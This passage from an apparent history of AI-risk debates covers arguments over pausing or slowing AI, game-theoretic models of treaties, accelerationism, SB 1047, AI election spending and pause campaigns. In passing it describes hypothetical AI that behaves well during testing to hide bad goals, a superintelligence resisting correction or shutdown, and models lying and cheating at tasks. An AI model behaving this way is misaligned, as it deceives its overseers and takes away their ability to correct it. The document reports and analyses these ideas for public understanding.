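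The opponents also doubted that governments would adopt a good pause. An actual pause would probably cover only some countries, and the least cautious researchers could move to the others or work for them remotely. Companies would exploit loopholes, for example by building models just under a size limit that used computing power more efficiently. A pause with no gaps would need a global authority strong enough to inspect every data centre, and that authority might become a permanent tyranny. If some countries refused to join, the rest might be tempted to attack them. Yudkowsky has said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike.

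Most of this concerns badly designed pauses, and a realistic pause should be compared with a realistic race, which also has secret projects and hostile governments. Still, campaigners can't choose exactly which law a parliament will pass. Public pressure might produce limits that bind companies with safety teams but miss others that say they are only building "tools".

Those who opposed a pause were also unusually hopeful about alignment, and much of the disagreement about a pause is about how hard alignment is. The opponents argued that training can directly adjust every number in a network, which nobody can do to a child's brain, so it would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people because the plan would serve no purpose. Someone who accepts this sees little to gain from a pause. But engineers can change every number without understanding what the numbers do. And if a system with bad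 goals behaves well in order to pass its tests, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the plan is useful during training, so training would not tend to remove it.

### How long should a pause last?

A pause is worth more if AI gets safer quickly while everyone waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Alignment research could therefore make disaster more likely. Suppose a ruler would launch a superintelligence at a 30% risk of disaster but never at 50%. A safety technique that cuts the risk from 50% to 30% would lead the ruler to launch, exposing humanity to a 30% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

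Bostrom examined the waiting time in his 2026 paper, which counts only people now alive. The answer depends heavily on the rate of safety progress. For a starting risk of 50%, and with the same life expectancies as before, his simplest model with waiting gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | About 9 years | 32% |
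| 10% | A little over 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

In the model, the best wait is longest when progress in reducing the risk is moderate. If progress is very slow, people die of old age while the risk hardly changes, so launching at once is best. If it is very fast, the danger soon becomes small enough to accept. Many people will think it mad to launch at a 50% risk because nobody is learning how to reduce it. That conclusion follows from counting a successful launch as 1,400 years of life for everyone.

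Other assumptions change the best waiting time. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes it longer, because the centuries people might gain count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, people have more reason to hurry. But once that life is good enough, making it a thousand times better barely changes the best wait, because the main aim is already to survive until it begins.

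*Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a summary of the paper, notes that Bostrom doesn't think his models imply a specific policy. A commenter on Bostrom's post complained that the paper states conclusions such as the surgery comparison directly, when it should say that they hold only if one cares solely about people now alive. The complaint is fair, since a reader who remembers only that comparison could mistake the paper for a general argument against delay.

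### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) whether a regulator can make two promises without knowing that rate. The first is that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will stay below about 1%. The second is that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late, a limit chosen because a rival might catch up by then.

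The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that, at full speed, getting from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months. In its worked example, that period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's regulator therefore has 18 + 12 = 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they use all the available computing power and are as productive as the AI Futures Project's estimates imply, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is about 17 months, which fits within 30 months. But if they are less than 57% as productive as that, the regulator must either accept more danger than the limit allows or let the rival catch up, whatever policy it chooses.

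Gan then looked for a policy that comes close to this minimum. In it, the company uses all its computing power for safety research before it starts to develop stronger models. Waiting helps because companies keep installing chips, and in the model computing power quadruples in a year. A company that normally uses half of its computing power to make models stronger could start a year late and follow the same schedule with only an eighth, leaving the rest for safety. The plan works because of the hardware growth that opponents of a pause fear, provided the company keeps to the original schedule.

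In the strictest version, where all the spare computing power goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to succeed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get nothing for the first two, which companies and their customers seem unlikely to accept. If safety research is as productive as the estimates imply, a less strict plan needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose about 4% of the value over five years.

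The model shows clearly how the two promises conflict, but the 75% and 8% figures both depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also assumes that knowledge gained from weaker models will protect people from stronger ones. Opponents of a pause doubt this, and if they are right, months of safety research at the start would achieve much less.

### Could two countries keep an agreement?

In that model, the rival only sets a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models it as a second country that can agree to pause and then cheat. This rival starts six months behind the leader and gets about 80% of its early progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If only the leader stops, this help runs out as the rival gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A leading country can therefore pause alone for a short time without losing its lead.

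If both countries pause, both gain, because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither overtakes the other. Each still has a reason to cheat, so they have to pay for inspections. The agreement can hold as long as inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost less than either country gains from the pause. Both countries could also keep racing, since neither wants to stop alone. This resembles the middle range of Grace's game, with the added cost of the inspections the two sides need to trust each other.

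The agreement becomes harder to keep over time because both countries continue to install chips during the pause, so a country that cheated later could reach the frontier sooner. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, which gives inspectors time to notice and the leader time to respond. After two years, it would need less than six months. In Gan's example, deterring cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to safety research and can check that the other is doing it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

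The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree to a pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than any of these periods, so the countries would need cheaper inspections or faster responses than in Gan's example. They could also stop installing chips. In the model, growth in computing power shortens the warning time, so limiting that growth would address the problem directly. It would also answer the fear of a sudden leap when the pause ends.

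The exact months are unreliable because Gan had to assume how much each country values winning. The cost of inspections also leaves out the risk that inspectors might see military secrets, which has made real arms-control treaties rare. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take nearly three times as much monitoring. This suggests negotiating early, while one side still has a clear lead, although the leader may then see the least reason to negotiate.

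### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 444* reported that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had made it respectable to discuss a pause or slowdown. Some people who then called for restraint preferred a slowdown to a pause. A proposal from September 2026 would slow AI development so that the progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years, and would keep to that pace until superintelligence arrived.

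The plan is attractive because nobody has to decide when to stop or when it is safe to start again. Alignment researchers would keep getting slightly stronger models to study, with no sudden leap at the end. Workers would have more time to retrain and governments more time to support people who lost their jobs, so it might also appeal to people who don't fear extinction. To enforce the plan, governments might need chips that can detect whether someone is using them to train a model or only to run one.

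Supporters of a pause reply that a slowdown has the same problems. Somebody still has to choose the right speed, and if nobody can tell when it is safe to end a pause, nobody can tell whether the next small step is safe either. They add that a government can more easily check that a company has stopped than that it is advancing at a fifth of its former speed. Some people therefore suggest halting after each advance until scientists understand the new models. This would still give alignment researchers the stronger models they want, but somebody would again have to decide when scientists understand enough.

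Companies are unlikely to do any of this alone. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that only a government can slow the leading companies, because competition and the need to repay their debts push them to keep going. The founders of the AI companies treated this competition as a reason to join in, but it is also a reason to want a rule that binds them all.

A person who accepts this can still choose alignment research. Some researchers think they would contribute more to it than to politics, and if doubling the speed of safety research is easier than halving the speed of AI, they should do that first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports putting significant effort into restraint but rejects the view that the safety community should give up technical work and campaign almost full-time. Restraint may fail or come late, and the models built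 in the meantime will need to be as safe as possible. Even a successful pause would achieve little if nobody used the time to work on alignment.

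## 2023 onwards: Accelerationists and their quarrel with alignment

People who argue about how long to pause AI agree that haste is dangerous. Accelerationists think the greater danger is going too slowly.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began partly as a joke about effective altruism. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, according to the reference entry *Effective accelerationism*.

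The movement gained a rich ally in Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he embraced accelerationism by name and listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

### The physics of e/acc

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and use up more of that energy. They infer that the universe favours whatever does this best. Life does it by replicating, intelligence by finding new resources, and capitalism by moving resources to the organisations that use them well. Jezos and bayeslord want people to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

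England's idea is about physical systems, and Jezos and bayeslord offer no calculation that extends it to companies or civilisations. Even if the universe favours such a future, it needn't be good. A reader replied under the notes with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer, because the nutrients in her body will feed new life.

Jezos and bayeslord also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind if machines carry intelligence forward instead of people. Andreessen, by contrast, writes that "all the machines work for us". So some accelerationists expect humans to stay in charge, and others would be content if they didn't. Alignment researchers can argue with the first group about evidence, but their disagreement with the second is partly about whether human survival matters.

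Most of what accelerationists want from governments depends on four claims rather than on the physics, and a person can accept some of those claims without the others.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

In June 2023 Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", as quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). He argued that AI is not a living being and that evolution has not primed it to fight for survival. In the same essay, he wrote that people own and control AI "like any other technology" (Andreessen, 2023).

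Alignment researchers reply that being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal, so their argument never relied on evolved instincts. They also doubt that people will keep control of a machine much more capable than they are, so Andreessen is assuming the point in dispute.

Other critics of alignment argue more carefully, based on how developers train AI. They say the most useful systems learned in tightly constrained settings that didn't reward seeking power, so the systems didn't learn to seek it. This fairly described the language models of early 2023, which learned mostly by imitating text. It fits less well when developers train systems by trial and error on long tasks, where extra money, access or time can help.

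Jezos and bayeslord add that people need not fear a "zombie" superintelligence, one without consciousness, because conscious minds would outcompete it. They give no evidence that consciousness would provide that advantage, and a conscious machine could also kill people.

### Can competition keep AI safe?

Jezos and bayeslord base their case for free markets on Fisher's theorem of natural selection, which holds that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose three equally large companies grow by 0%, 10% and 20% a year. The industry grows by 10% in the first year and by about 10.6% in the second, although no company is growing any faster, because the fastest one now makes up more of the industry. If a regulator made all three work in the same way, this increase in the growth rate would disappear. Jezos and bayeslord also think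 that regulators' models of society are far too simple to predict what a rule will do. Andreessen makes a similar point, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among buyers and sellers.

Competition rewards whatever makes a company grow faster, even if that is skipping safety tests.

Alignment researchers can accept that markets prevent many failures. If a company sells a model that deletes customers' files, it will soon fix the model or lose those customers. But market pressure works less well when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and it can't work after a disaster that kills everyone.

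### How many lives does delay cost?

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Few alignment researchers deny that delay does harm, which Bostrom has been calculating since 2003, but they think the risk of going faster is worse.

Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would reduce the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Even counting only people now alive, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). If superintelligence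 would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million should therefore hurry, since no delay could reduce it by that much. If they put it at 10%, they should wait if a year of safety work would remove more than about a thirteenth of that risk. Delay leads to deaths on both views, but this supports acceleration only if the risk is very small or waiting does little to reduce it.

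### Do safety rules concentrate power?

In his argument about power, Andreessen draws a comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on principle and bootleggers grew rich from the ban. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, the Baptists of AI spread a moral panic and the bootleggers exploit it. For example, a large AI company might welcome expensive rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. In the manifesto, Andreessen lists "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" among his enemies. He also includes "existential risk" among the names for what he sees as a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation.

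This worry has much more support among alignment researchers than the other three claims. Some researchers opposed a pause in 2023 because the authority that enforced it might become a tyranny. But a lack of rules can also concentrate power, if one company builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it. Legislators can exempt small developers from the rules. Accelerationists also have bootleggers of their own, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that the rules would restrain.

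### What the two sides share

Much of the manifesto could have come from the founders of the Singularity Institute, and both sides reject the idea that AI is a passing fad. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff", calls AI a universal problem solver, and imagines 50 billion people on Earth and descendants among the stars. He names Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts also impressed Bill Joy and Shane Legg, as a patron saint.

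Many alignment researchers share Andreessen's liking for nuclear power and his impatience with rules that hold up useful inventions, but they want AI to be an exception. Andreessen allows no exceptions, and blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build nuclear plants. Some rationalists suspect that he and others refuse exceptions deliberately. On their theory, accelerationists think the public can only be for progress or against it, so admitting one real danger would lead to restrictions on everything else.

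Accelerationists and the alignment community disagree about whether a highly capable AI is safe by default. If it is, competition will produce better machines, and every delay means the deaths of people AI could have saved. If it isn't, competition encourages companies to build something none of them can control, and it may harm the people a safe AI would have helped.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

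Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, looked for a position between the two. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he argued that delaying technology does great harm but that AI should be developed with unusual care. He called his alternative d/acc, for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential acceleration. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development but adds the condition that people's protection shouldn't depend on a central authority.

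Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect the new virus within a day of its sequencing, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions. The disease dies out because 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Buterin thinks e/acc ignores how dangerous the world becomes when attack is easier than defence. He also thinks a slowdown can't last forever, because whoever finds a way to cheat gets ahead.

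The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety. Fifty years might be long enough to build all these defences, but AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. He was confident in defence partly because people had fixed problems such as smog and the ozone hole after years of damage, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

Buterin's answer moved him much closer to the people who want to slow AI down. He would begin by making users and companies pay for the harm their AI causes. He would also consider charging the owners of equipment that an AI hacked, to give them a reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a fresh authorisation every week.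 Although he opposes slowing technology in general, he had designed a way to pause AI worldwide in an emergency.

### Effective altruists who want faster AI

A few effective altruists support acceleration outright. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, who had worked at the research group Epoch, co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI. He still considered himself an effective altruist and accepted most of the movement's principles, but he thought the case for slowing AI rested on questionable factual assumptions.

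A campaigner for a pause publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". Other critics complained that donors had supported Epoch's forecasting to make AI safer, and feared that funders would now hesitate to support forecasters with unorthodox opinions. Barnett replied that he had not diverted any charitable money, and defenders pointed out that he had publicly argued against slowing AI for more than two years. He complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value in the movement. The abuse lends his complaint some support, but several effective altruists who disagreed with him about AI defended his right to call himself one.

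### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, a month after Andreessen published the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and both left the board.

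Accelerationists saw this as the danger they had described, because a few people who feared AI and answered to nobody had almost destroyed one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. Many alignment researchers drew a different lesson. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board control so that it could overrule commercial interests, but staff and investors forced the board to back down when it used that power.

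Both readings assume that the directors acted out of fear of AI, but there is little evidence that they did. According to OpenAI's summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had, among other things, given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, but the press oversimplified it as a fight between doomers and accelerationists.

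### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the two sides argued over a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Developers would have had to test these models for safety before release, and could have been liable for damage if they were careless. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. After legislators amended it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

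Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because its thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 was probably exempt. He thought the bill was wrong to rely on training costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a similar reason. He wrote that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Accelerationists got the veto they wanted, but Newsom's reasoning supported a broader law. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

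### The spending committees

After fighting over laws, both sides began spending on American elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums provided they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. NOTUS reported that the network and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

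A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. An accelerationist can call this bootlegging, since Anthropic might gain from rules that burden its competitors.

Leading the Future won its first three contests, all Republican primaries in safe seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In June the networks fought over Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. He lost, although Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026), in *AI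 super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, noted. Sataua's figures for this and some of the closest races in November show that both networks backed losers:

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | | Graham lost |
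| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, by the count Sataua used. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another count, which puts the total at $72.3 million, of which the accelerationist side spent $27.9 million. The other $44.4 million came from safety groups and from populists whose complaints about AI are much broader. In late June, Fortune (2026) had put the two sides' spending at $22 million and nearly $28 million. The accelerationists therefore added little to their spending in the months before the election, when the public was increasingly angry about data centres and jobs. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested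 general-election races.

Their opponents did well. All 11 candidates whom two populist committees had targeted lost, by Gage's count, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing in *AISN #85* for the Center for AI Safety, cautioned that it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results, even though the Center might have wanted to claim a victory. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption or the cost of living. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the industry's Republican candidates might have lost anyway. Voters may also have opposed data centres for reasons other than fear of extinction.

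### The accelerationists after the summer of 2026

The elections changed the accelerationists' tactics more than their stated beliefs. In Gage's guide, updated three days after the vote, they still hold that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Their demand for one national law sounds more moderate than the manifesto, but a weak national law would also override stronger state laws.

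By then, the summer's AI incidents had made it respectable to discuss a slowdown, and heads of leading AI companies were calling for one. Accelerationists could explain those calls as self-interested, since the leading companies might benefit if everyone slowed down. The incidents are harder to explain away, because anyone who believes that capable AI is safe by default now has to argue that engineers will fix each failure before a much worse one happens.

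According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future, which the president of Altman's company helps to fund, had just over $20 million left at the end of the election.

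## 2023 onwards: Campaigns to pause, freeze or refuse AI

Before 2023, hardly anyone who feared extinction from AI had asked the public to help stop AI development. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

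The institute's 2015 letter had only called for more research, while its 2023 letter asked companies to pause some of their work. No company announced a pause, but the letter brought the idea to newspapers and politicians, who had rarely heard it before.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads could sign because the statement didn't commit them to anything. It made the fear of extinction respectable, and that November the British government held an international summit on AI safety, though by then the success of ChatGPT had given governments other reasons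 to act.

AI ethics researchers objected to both texts. The March letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Bender later made a similar complaint about the May statement. The complaint fits the May statement better, because it mentioned no harm from AI except extinction, while the March letter also raised propaganda and lost jobs and proposed making developers liable for harm.

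### MIRI calls for a halt

Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. MIRI, which he had co-founded, moved in the same direction. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

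An alignment researcher who found MIRI's strategy baffling tried to explain it in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*. MIRI argues that people will build an AI that is smarter than they are and pursues goals on its own, that those goals won't match human goals closely enough, and that the AI will eventually get its way, whether that takes a day or a century. MIRI's leaders put the chance of disaster above 90%, so they favour a halt even though they expect not to get one.

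Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah have worked on alignment for years and know these arguments well, but they think disaster is much less likely. Much of the disagreement is about the second step. More hopeful researchers think the first very capable AI only has to follow instructions, because people could then correct it as it improved and use it to help align its successors. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that cares about future outcomes would resist correction.

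MIRI's leaders also expect people to make mistakes under pressure. Even if alignment is fairly easy, rival teams may quarrel, cut corners and discover problems too late. This is perhaps their most persuasive point, because it concerns existing companies rather than future AI systems.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public arguing that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. If they are right, it makes no difference who builds it, so the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong to think that a careful builder would help.

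### The draft treaty

Two months later, MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so readers don't have to believe that disaster is nearly certain to accept their case. They compare this with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also argue that alignment is not on track, because developers still can't reliably stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from lying and cheating at their tasks.

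The main terms are:

- Nobody may train a new model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone who uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.
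- The United States and China lead the coalition. Members can use export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to co-operate and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, someone with 16 of them in a basement could pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. A cheat who wanted results sooner would need more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find. Better algorithms would weaken this protection by getting more ability out of the same number of operations, so the treaty also restricts research.

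The treaty would be much stricter than a pause at the frontier. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt, which might last decades, would forgo benefits, give up America's lead and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist.

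They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries would therefore eventually have to cover everyone else. In Gan's model, agreements broke down partly because countries kept installing chips they could use to cheat. The draft treaty would address this by having the chips inspected, at first in person, but governments that guard their data centres closely would find that hard to accept.

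### PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI

While MIRI wrote for governments and book buyers, PauseAI tried to build a mass movement. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on the chat service Discord. It wants an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Its British branch held its first protest that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, recalls in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that only he and the organiser came.

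PauseAI's leaders think politicians already hear good arguments about extinction but have no voters pressing them to act. A member of the European Parliament told them that she agreed with them but needed more public support. They therefore treat marches as a way of showing how many people care, and have built a tool that lets a supporter email a representative in under a minute. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leaders.)

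StopAI, a smaller American group, wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. It uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. PauseAI avoids such tactics, because it wants to look like a mainstream campaign that any voter could join.

ControlAI concentrates on persuading lawmakers in private. Samuel, a former safety scientist in Bengio's research group who writes online as Ishual, carries out its Canadian campaign. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports that he has briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, each for at least half an hour. That is nearly a third of the country's parliament, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. One persistent person can get this much access, but politicians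 risk much less by signing a statement than by voting to restrict an industry.

The campaigns also gained a stronger shared demand in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only once most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It has no end date, whereas the 2023 letter would have let companies resume after six months regardless of what had been learned. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama.

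### The wider coalition of 2026

Meanwhile, many people had begun to oppose AI for other reasons. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) reported that artists and activists were organising over copyright, jobs and creative control, after a social media backlash against "slop", or low-quality AI content. Pause advocates and these campaigners started to work together.

In March 2026 an unusual mix of organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. They included PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

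In August, several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that campaigns for federal laws on AI. It organised a national walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page names partners including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United and groups formed to oppose dangerous AI. It quotes Anthropic and OpenAI employees who think AI might kill everyone, then lists stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance as harms that have already begun.

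KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported that activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Irreplaceable had compared its plans to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982. The AI campaign has been much smaller so far, though the nuclear campaign had been organising for longer. The nuclear campaign is also a mixed precedent, because the superpowers never adopted the freeze but did sign a major disarmament treaty in 1987.

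In Britain, support for PauseAI surged in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. As IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described, campaigners took the warnings to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts PauseAI's London rally on 21 November at around 1,000 people. The figure is rough, and Mills writes for a small trade site. If it is about right, the rally was roughly three times as large as a London march that PauseAI helped to organise in February, but at most one person turned out for every 20 who had signed up. (Many of them would have lived far from London.)

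Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and the campaign group Pull The Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street in a "March Against The Machines". Some placards warned that AI would stop humanity, but Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* had recruited marchers without mentioning extinction. It cited data centres, misinformation, copyright, surveillance, and the particular harm to women, racialised people and trans people. It called for democratic oversight and regulation, but not for a pause.

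| Group | Main demand | Main reasons | Tactics | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An international pause on advanced AI | Extinction and other catastrophes | Marches, local groups, emails to politicians | Over 15 countries; around 1,000 at its largest rally |
| StopAI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Extinction | Blockades and other civil disobedience | Small |
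| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Extinction | Briefings for lawmakers, online videos | Over 135 lawmakers briefed in Canada |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development, then federal rules | Jobs, climate, privacy and survival | Walkouts and a petition | 50 cities and campuses; about two dozen people outside OpenAI |
| Pull The Plug | Democratic control of AI | Environment, copyright, surveillance, democracy | Marches | Hundreds in London |

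### Where the alliance holds and where it strains

For now, these groups can often support the same action. Residents who block a data centre to protect their water supply also leave an AI company with less computing power, at least until it finds another site. Nurses and pause advocates can both ask Congress for a freeze. Some people have several of these worries at once. According to PauseAI's leaders, people who had come to the February march in London because of present harms took up the demand for a pause at the end.

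The alliance would be harder to maintain if the pause advocates won. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, including those trained on copied books and pictures. The data centres running those models would still need electricity and water, and employers could still replace staff with AI. An illustrator might therefore march for a freeze, see governments adopt one, and still lose her income to a model trained on her own work. Similarly, a law that made companies pay artists would do little to prevent extinction.

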